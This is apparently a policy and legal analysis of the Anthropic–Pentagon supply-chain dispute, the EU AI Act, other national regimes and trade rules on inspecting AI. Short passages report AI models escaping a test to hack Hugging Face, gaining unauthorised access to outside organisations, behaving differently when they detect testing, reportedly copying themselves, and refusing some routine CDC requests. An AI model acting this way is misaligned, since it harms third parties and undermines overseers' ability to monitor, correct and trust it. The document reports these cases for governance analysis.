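The dispute was about what the Pentagon could do with Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting process for top-secret work. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could identify a target and launch a strike by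 itself.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law had not been written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible.

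On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day the Pentagon's negotiator sent Anthropic new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

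### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth's designation relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Congress first enacted one, section 3252 of title 10 of the United States Code, after 2010 because it was concerned that attackers could reach military systems through a globalised electronics industry. The other, section 4713 of title 41, was part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two laws define a supply chain risk in similar but not identical ways.

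| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" |
| To what | A national security system | Covered information technology |
| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "degrade" it | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "manipulate" it |
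| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none, but the secretary must explain the decision to Congress | Notice and a chance to respond, which the agency can delay in an emergency |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Both laws allow exclusion only if "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. An agency that wanted safer models might be expected to consider testing models before banning them.

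Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco heard the case on section 3252. On 26 March 2026, she issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the designation. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, which docketed the appeal on 2 April, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026).

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the law was aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She reasoned that if stubborn bargaining could make a company an "adversary", the word would no longer limit the secretary's power.

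The Pentagon had also said that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Lin found no evidence that it could. After Anthropic delivers a model for national security use, it cannot change the model, shut it down, or see what users ask. Each new version is a separate model, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before using. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found serious faults in the procedure. Hegseth did not specify in his notices to Congress which milder measures he had considered. The risk assessment came from the official negotiating with Anthropic, although the regulations assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence.

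Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. By then the government had conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. The ruling left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

The case on section 4713 went to the D.C. Circuit, which in April declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court described the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained" and was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology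 "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. The opinion begins from the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. These restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

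### What the appeals judges disagreed about

Because section 4713 refers to "any person", the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The company argued that the law still required ill intent, since Congress had passed it to deal with hostile states and other bad actors. The majority disagreed, relying mainly on the meaning of the statute's verbs. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant something. Under that reading, a company's actions can make it a risk regardless of its reasons for them.

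Henderson used the same methods of interpretation but reached the opposite conclusion. She read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deception. She pointed out that the majority's definition would turn an ordinary contract term into a security risk whenever the supplier could enforce it and the Pentagon thought it too restrictive.

Both readings have some support. Congress put "maliciously" next to only one of the verbs, which suggests the others don't need malice. But a general word at the end of a list usually takes its meaning from the words before it, and this list starts with sabotage. Henderson's reading also gives the law a clearer boundary. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

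The two courts also drew different conclusions from the facts. Lin discussed a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the military operation in a remark to another supplier, but the company did nothing to stop it and told the Pentagon it had no objection.

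Those details are persuasive evidence against a plan of sabotage. They matter less to the majority's argument, which requires only that Claude might refuse a lawful order at a bad moment. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the same argument in support of the Pentagon, saying that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer's institute is close to the Trump administration, but any army could reasonably have this worry. It is less clear that the worry justified a security designation, since the Pentagon could have bought from someone else.

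The statutes' different wording explains only some of the conflict between the courts. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on regulation, and had given it a fair chance to respond.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request. The petition was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.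 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### How far the ruling reaches model behaviour

If the September decision survives, it will establish that a supply-chain law can apply to how a developer trained its model. For example, an agency could exclude a model whose developer deliberately trained it to pass data to outsiders, without proving that the developer worked for a foreign state. The agency could probably also exclude a model that outsiders can easily trick, since "any person" might then manipulate the agency's systems through it.

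The majority's reading covers Anthropic's deliberate safeguards more clearly than it covers an unintended failure of the kind that safety tests look for. If manipulating something means arranging or controlling it skilfully, a developer whose model unexpectedly starts attacking other computers hasn't manipulated anything. The model carried out the attack, and a model is presumably not a "person".

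The remedy is also narrow. Section 4713 lets an agency keep a product out of its own supply chain, including products that reach it through contractors, but it doesn't let the agency tell a developer how to train models for everyone else. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department said in the San Francisco case that even military contractors could keep using Claude for their other work under the section 3252 designation. An agency can ask for a test in the contract, and the Pentagon was already testing each version of Claude before the dispute. But a customer tests the model it is about to buy, while the testing condition applies when the developer is still training the model and may have no customer for it.

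Other countries should be cautious about the precedent, because Anthropic is an American company dealing with its own government, and a foreign developer might have fewer rights. Lin thought that Congress had left the usual protections out of section 3252 because most hostile adversaries are foreign and cannot claim them. *Ralls* suggests that a foreign-owned company with property in the United States would still be entitled to see the unclassified evidence.

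The Pentagon also objected to a developer's restrictions, whereas a safety condition would require them. The majority accepted that a government customer may refuse a product too restricted for its purposes. It doesn't follow that a government may order a company to add restrictions to a product it sells to others.

### Should "national security" cover AI catastrophe?

Some governments could try to solve these problems by interpreting "national security" more broadly, and there is a serious case for doing so. Ordinary people would be surprised if their government had no power to act on a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, just because the developer's owner was friendly. Parliament left the term undefined in the 2021 investment Act, and courts usually defer to ministers about new threats. Using existing powers is also faster than passing a new law, and which model is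 best at hacking can change several times while a legislature debates a bill.

A term as broad as "national security" also helps a government that wants less safety. In the Anthropic case, officials invoked national security to punish a company for keeping two safeguards. If ministers can call an untested model a threat to the nation, their successors can say the same of a model that refuses too many requests. Weak court review makes this worse. A developer can complain that it didn't see the evidence, but it will find it hard to argue in court that the test was badly designed or the danger exaggerated, which are the things people disagree about in AI safety.

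Developers may also share less, because a company that finds a worrying ability in its own model will hesitate to tell a government that could use the finding as grounds to exclude the company. Allies might see the conditions as protectionism, and a very broad reading could strain the security exceptions in trade treaties.

On balance, the broad reading of these laws is easier to defend in an emergency than as a permanent system. If evaluators find that a model could do severe damage to the host country's people, ministers should be able to delay its expansion while they investigate, provided they publish their reasons and the order expires. A regular duty to test needs a law that says which models it covers, what the tests measure and how a company can appeal. The EU AI Act is an attempt at such a law.

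A broader definition of national security would also not help where no transaction triggers a review. Even if CFIUS treated every frontier model as a threat to national security, it would have no deal to review when a foreign developer built a data centre on ordinary land. A host government that is offering the developer land or cheap power can instead write a testing condition into the contract, without having to argue that an ally's company is a threat.

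## Laws and agreements written for AI safety

The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on any company that offers a sufficiently powerful model in the EU, wherever the company is headquartered. The EU can therefore apply these duties to an American developer without waiting for a takeover or treating the company as a threat. South Korea has a similar but much weaker law. Britain has none and depends on developers to cooperate.

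| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | British voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Offering a model in the EU whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations | AI that affects Korean users or markets, with training of at least 10²⁶ operations | The developer agrees to a test |
| Target | The developer | The AI company | The developer |
| Duties | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft | Assess and reduce risks, report the results to the ministry | None in law |
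| Powers | Demand information and access, order changes, restrict or recall the model | Order corrections | None over the developer |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) | None |

### What the EU requires

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add models below the threshold.

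Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. A company from outside the EU needs a representative there to deal with the Office.

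Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which asks them to define levels of risk by what a model can do. But each company sets its own levels, as Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, and can change them. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, a new model already met its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. It said the model did not pose the level of risk that the threshold was meant to capture, and in May it rewrote the threshold. The change may have been sensible, since a badly worded threshold can catch a harmless model. But a regulator that relies on companies' own definitions will find it hard to tell whether a company has corrected a threshold or weakened it.

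The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. A developer that challenges a fine could get a fuller hearing than a company fighting an American investment order, because the EU's Court of Justice can re-examine the fine and cancel, reduce or increase it.

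In 2026, the EU postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, through an amending law called the AI Omnibus. The rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Enforcement of the duties for powerful models began on schedule.

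The EU AI Act does not affect member states' responsibility for national security, and it exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A French minister who distrusted a Chinese developer would therefore have to act under French security law. The exemption refers to systems, not models, so a model sold to the public should remain covered even if an army also uses it. A model built solely for an army is probably exempt.

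### The first dispute over the Act's reach

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked the developers of the most powerful models extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

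By then, an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents about the incidents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had already told reporters in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

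In November the Commission was still gathering facts, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

The companies have a serious legal defence because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) say this means the Act does not cover the tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports similar doubts among legal experts.

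The exemption for pre-market testing does not cover testing in "real-world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose. An agent's accidental escape onto the internet happens in the real world but hardly fits that definition. The Commission has two better arguments that the Act applies. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. And if the model in a test was already on sale, the test was not pre-market.

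It would be odd if a law about systemic risk did not cover a model that had already broken into other people's computers, but fining a company on an uncertain reading of an exemption would be unfair. The Commission could publish its interpretation now and impose fines only for later incidents.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act does not clearly give it that power. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold. They may learn this during training, so the AI Office may hear about a model before customers do. But the notification duty applies to companies that put models on the European market, and they don't need the Office's approval before a release.

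Staffing also limits enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check what developers say about computing power and test results.

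### South Korea's law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, five months after the EU's safety requirements for the most powerful AI began to apply. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, nevertheless calls South Korea the first country to set such requirements. The Korean safety rules apply to AI trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists further criteria, including state-of-the-art technology and a broad potential effect on fundamental rights.

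According to the law firm Baker Botts, a company with such a system has to identify, assess and reduce its risks, prepare for incidents and report to the science ministry by set deadlines. A developer could probably meet these duties without letting any outsider test the model.

South Korea's AI law applies to foreign companies whose AI affects people in the country. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a foreign company with no Korean office must appoint a local representative if it has annual revenue above 1 trillion won, AI service revenue above 10 billion won, or at least a million daily users in Korea. OpenAI and Google are both large enough, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

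The Korean law's penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won. For "high-impact" AI, which the law regulates by use, a company is fined only if it ignores an order to correct the problem, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). The government has also promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicts that very few models will ever meet the 10²⁶ threshold. That prediction may prove wrong as training runs grow, and the first models to meet the threshold are likely to be foreign. A large developer would comply mainly to stay on good terms with the Korean government, because the fine is too small to matter to it.

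### Britain's voluntary tests

Developers usually give AISI access to a new model shortly before its release. Some also share material that customers never see. OpenAI, for example, said in September 2025 that it had given the institute versions of its models with some safeguards removed, prototypes of new safeguards, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. AISI's testers look for dangerous abilities and for ways around the safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

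A company can end the arrangement at any time, and it decides which models to share, how long the testers get and whether to fix what they find. AISI cannot delay a release. It can also lose access for reasons unrelated to the company, as it did for 17 days in autumn 2026 at the White House's request. Only new legislation would give AISI a right to access.

There is a good argument for keeping the system voluntary, because a company that trusts AISI may offer a model without safeguards and let its engineers talk freely. Under legal orders, it may hand over the minimum and send its lawyers. Parliament could keep most of that cooperation by creating a reserve power that ministers could use only after a developer refused a reasonable request. Developers would then know that ministers could overrule a refusal. The power would be less useful if the US government told the company not to comply.

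Joint declarations require even less of companies. Canada and several other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The text describes a "common responsibility" to build AI that is safe and widely available (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*). Such a declaration gives officials no right to demand a test, though it can make refusing one embarrassing for a company.

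### Conditions in a contract

A host country without a suitable law can still offer a firm land, a grid connection, a subsidy or a large public order for software in return for safety commitments. A contract can cover a model that is still in training, a stage that market rules cover poorly. For example, it could require the developer to give notice before a very large training run, or to let AISI test a new model before the developer's own staff start relying on it.

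A government may ask for little, as Britain did in its agreement with OpenAI. In a memorandum of July 2025, the company and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said they would explore investment in British data centres, look for uses of AI in public services, and share more technical information with AISI about capabilities and security risks. The memorandum creates no legal obligations, and OpenAI broke no promise when it paused Stargate UK nine months later.

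Governments can set firmer conditions when they are paying. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidises chip factories, and a company that takes the money must agree not to significantly expand its chip production in China for ten years. If it breaks that agreement, the government can reclaim the whole grant. This condition is meant to protect security, but the same method could be used for AI safety. A government could subsidise a data centre on condition that the recipient tests its models, and reclaim the money if it does not.

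Ordinary contract law compensates people for losses, so if a developer skips a promised test and nothing goes wrong, the host government may have no loss to prove. The contract therefore needs to set its own penalty, such as repayment of a subsidy or loss of priority for electricity. It also has to bind the developer, which often rents computing power from someone else. A government that deals only with the owner of the building must make the owner pass the conditions on to its tenants.

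Contracts cover only the companies that want something from the host country, and two countries competing for the same data centre may both drop the safety terms. The public may never see the terms unless the government insists on publishing them.

### The rules in the developers' home country

Most of the companies concerned are American, so some of their duties come from American states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train frontier models and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

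New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an annual independent audit, which no other state had required, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

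These laws help people in other countries, since anyone can read a published framework and a safer model is safer everywhere. But a British minister cannot enforce them, and the incident reports go to state officials. The definitions can also be narrow. California, for example, counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, so a hack like the one on Hugging Face may not qualify.

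The US federal government relies on voluntary measures. Newsday (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 created a framework for officials to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. The details of the framework are confidential. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked President Trump to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

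### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (listed under SpaceX in later statements) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking. An internal team and an outside auditor should both check that the controls work. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

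*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the accord mentions the possibility of later laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

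The accord applies from training onward, so it covers more of a model's life cycle than the EU's market rules do. Its weakness is that each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. Financial audits work in a similar way, but the law sets standards for financial auditors and penalties for breaking them. A host government could make access to the safety audits a condition of a contract. This would add little work for the developer, which has already promised to have the audits done, though it might fear that a frank report would leak.

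### Models that developers keep to themselves

An American developer could rent a British data centre, train a very capable model there and use it only for its own research. The EU's duties for powerful models would be unlikely to apply, because the company would not have put the model on the European market. Korean law would apply only if the model affected Korean users or markets. AISI could test the model only if the developer offered it. The model could therefore be more capable than anything on sale, and the host country might not know it exists.

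Unreleased models can cause harm, as the break-in at the Australian health website showed, and are sometimes much more capable than public ones. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. Bello cites this as a sign of how much outsiders cannot see. If a model speeds up AI research, the company that built it is also likely to use it internally before releasing it, since it would help build the next model.

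The American and Chinese governments have both dropped measures that could have given them information about unreleased AI models. In 2025 the US government revoked an order that required developers to report any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bello notes that a 2023 Chinese draft regulation covered unreleased systems, but the final version exempted them.

California's SB 53 fills part of the gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. In the British example, an office in California might therefore receive a warning about a model in a British data centre while the British government received nothing.

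### A joint demand from Canada and the EU

Bello argues that Canada and the EU should use their Montreal summit to jointly demand visibility into unreleased models. Signatories from 29 countries and the Commission have already backed a Finnish and Norwegian call for an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", and Canada has separately proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. Neither body could do much about a model unless its members knew it existed.

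At the least, visibility would mean that a developer tells the two governments when an internal model passes an agreed level of ability. The developer could also share its own test results or let government testers use the model. The EU has more leverage to require this, because it could amend the AI Act to make any company selling a powerful model in Europe also disclose its best internal one. Developers would be reluctant to give up European customers to avoid filing a confidential notice.

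One difficulty is deciding when a model has crossed a threshold. Researchers at Fudan University in China reported in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had passed a "red line" by copying themselves, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. Bello also notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. This difficulty is a strong objection to automatic penalties but a weaker one to disclosure, because a developer can report an uncertain result and explain the doubt.

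The rule would also need a precise trigger. Developers produce many versions of a model during training, most of which nobody uses, and a duty to report each one would overwhelm the AI Office with reports. A better trigger would be the point at which a company's staff start using a model widely in their work, or let it act with little supervision.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because a list of the strongest unreleased models would interest spies and competitors, and news of a breakthrough could move share prices. Governments could limit the risk by asking for test results instead of model weights and by showing the results only to a few officials with security clearance. Some risk of leaks would remain and would grow with every country that joined.

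American opposition may be the most serious obstacle. The White House objected to British testing of new models, and it could object even more to sharing models that the companies have no plans to release. Market access gives the EU some leverage over the developers but much less over the US government. If Washington forbade disclosure, a company would have to disobey either the US or the EU, and it could lose far more by defying the US, which controls most of its data centres.

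## Trade rules on inspecting and restricting foreign software

Trade agreements limit what a government can demand of foreign companies, even when its own laws allow the demand. Aaronson (2025) explains in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that exceptions in these agreements let governments break the rules for other important goals, such as protecting public health or national security.

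The purpose of a condition determines which exception to trade rules a host country can use. A host that restricts a company because it distrusts the company's home state needs a security exception, while one that wants to protect people from a dangerous product can use an exception for human life and health. The two exceptions have different legal tests, so a host that gives the wrong reason for a condition could lose a case it might have won.

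A host government needs an exception only if it has broken a trade rule. The most awkward rule for AI testing is a fairly new one that bars governments from demanding *source code*, the instructions that programmers write to make software.

### Clauses that protect source code

Negotiators introduced these clauses to stop governments from making foreign companies reveal their technology as a condition of doing business. In *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022), Irion gives China as an example of a country accused of this. The table compares the clauses in the Trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP), the US–Mexico–Canada agreement (USMCA) and the EU–UK agreement. The wording comes from Irion's appendix, the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023) and the EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement's *Digital Trade* title.

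| | CPTPP, Article 14.17 | USMCA, Article 19.16 | EU–UK, Article 207 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Source code of mass-market software | Source code of any software, and algorithms expressed in it | Source code of any software |
| Forbidden demand | Access as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | The same | Access for any purpose, unless an exception applies |
| Exception for regulators | None for access, though they can order changes to the code | A "specific" investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action | Laws on the public safety of "users online" |
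| Outside the clause | Critical infrastructure software, commercial contracts | Government purchasing | Voluntary commercial transfers |

Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, point out that under the CPTPP a government can make a company change its code to comply with the law, but the exception doesn't let the government see the code. The exclusion of critical infrastructure would help a government that wanted to read a telecoms supplier's code, as Britain read Huawei's with the company's agreement.

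Under the USMCA, the argument is about the word "specific". Irion thinks the word allows access case by case, but not a general duty to open code to inspectors before a product goes on sale, and Jones and colleagues think the same. A regulator could argue that it may start a separate examination of each frontier model. That reading is possible, but a law requiring every developer to hand over its code before release would closely resemble the demand the clause forbids.

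The EU–UK exception is the most useful of the three for safety, although a hospital patient harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack may not count as a "user online". It also covers only demands made by a "regulatory body". AISI isn't one, so British ministers would probably need a regulator to make the demand.

Each clause protects only companies from the other member countries. According to DFAT's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)* (2026), the CPTPP's twelve members include Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia, but not the United States or China. An American developer therefore has no CPTPP protection in Britain, but it is protected in Canada and Mexico under the USMCA, and in Japan under a 2019 agreement with almost the same clause. China belongs to RCEP, a large Asia-Pacific agreement that has no source-code clause. Even a protected company normally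 can't enforce the clause itself and has to persuade its government to bring a case.

### Model weights and test access

None of these agreements defines source code. Irion uses the dictionary meaning, a program written in a programming language, and concludes that the clauses cover machine-learning algorithms when they are written as code. Jones and colleagues report that computer science has no settled definition, and they think a reasonable reader could extend the term to training data.

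Model weights fit the term "source code" poorly, because they are numbers that developers store separately from the code that runs the model. The USMCA also protects an algorithm ("a defined sequence of steps"), but only if it is expressed in the source code. Weights are therefore probably outside the source code clause, but this is untested. *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), from the trade-compliance association ICPA, notes that the agreement doesn't expressly address weights. By October 2026, ICPA had found no completed ruling on any part of the digital chapter.

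Irion also worries about the application programming interface (API), through which other programs send requests to a model and get its answers. Programmers write APIs in source code, so Irion argues that the clauses restrict laws that force a company to open one to auditors. This seems too pessimistic about ordinary tests, because a tester who sends a model a question and reads the reply sees no more code than a paying customer does. Still, Jones and colleagues want future agreements to exclude APIs explicitly, and that would be an easy way to remove the doubt.

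On the more natural reading, the clauses would apply to different kinds of testing roughly as follows:

| What the testers want | Does a source-code clause apply? |
|---|---|
| Answers from the finished model | Probably not |
| Answers from a version without safeguards | Probably not |
| The weights, or the model's internal activity | Probably not, but with more doubt |
| The code that trains or runs the model | Yes, unless an exception applies |

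Most of AISI's tests are in the first two rows, and they are also voluntary. The clauses are a bigger problem for a thorough audit. Jones and colleagues argue that auditors assess a system better when they can see its inner workings and how the developer built it, and that shallow tests can create false confidence.

According to Jones and colleagues, the EU had to scale back its plans for the AI Act to keep them consistent with the source-code clauses in its trade agreements. The United States withdrew its support for such clauses in October 2023 because it wanted more freedom to regulate. New Zealand stopped negotiating them after a tribunal found that the CPTPP clause didn't adequately address Māori concerns about biased algorithms.

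ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) lists source-code protection among USMCA's most important commitments, but the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab* warns that the source-code clause could impede AI regulation. Companies have a real interest in keeping their code secret, but Jones and colleagues doubt that these clauses add much protection, since the governments that force companies to disclose code haven't signed them. Trade-secret law already gives companies a right they can enforce themselves.

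CPTPP members now have a chance to revise their clause. In a joint statement published by the UK government, ministers told officials to start negotiating updates to the agreement's e-commerce rules from early 2026. The review that led to this decision recommended provisions on AI. Jones and colleagues suggest, among other changes, allowing assessments "by or on behalf of" a regulator, which would let governments use private auditors. It is unclear whether the existing exceptions cover such auditors.

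### The security exception

Almost every trading country, including the United States and China, belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) requires members to treat services from all other members equally. A member also can't favour its own companies or impose certain limits on access in the sectors it has agreed to open. A ban on Chinese AI services could break several of these rules, while a safety test that applies to all companies may break none. The test could still look discriminatory if only American and Chinese companies build models powerful enough to need it.

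The GATS security exception lets a member take action it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action concerns the supply of services to armed forces or nuclear materials, or is taken during "war or other emergency in international relations". To use the exception for an AI model on public sale, a host government would normally have to show that there is such an emergency.

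The WTO first ruled on a security exception of this kind in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, which concerned the parallel and nearly identically worded clause for trade in goods. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Central Asia, and argued that the WTO panel hearing Ukraine's complaint had no jurisdiction over a security measure. The panel disagreed. According to the CIS Arbitration Forum's *Russia* (2019), the panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state.

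The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency. It then gave Russia a lot of freedom to define its security interests and choose how to protect them, provided Russia acted in good faith and the restrictions had a plausible link to the emergency. Russia won because the panel found that an emergency had existed between the two countries since 2014. *Separating the Political from the Economic* calls the panel's reasoning about the link between the restrictions and the emergency circular, and argues for a stricter economic assessment.

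Later panels have been less willing to accept security claims. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, and that this could justify keeping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it saw no connection between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute a pirate service stealing the broadcaster's programmes.

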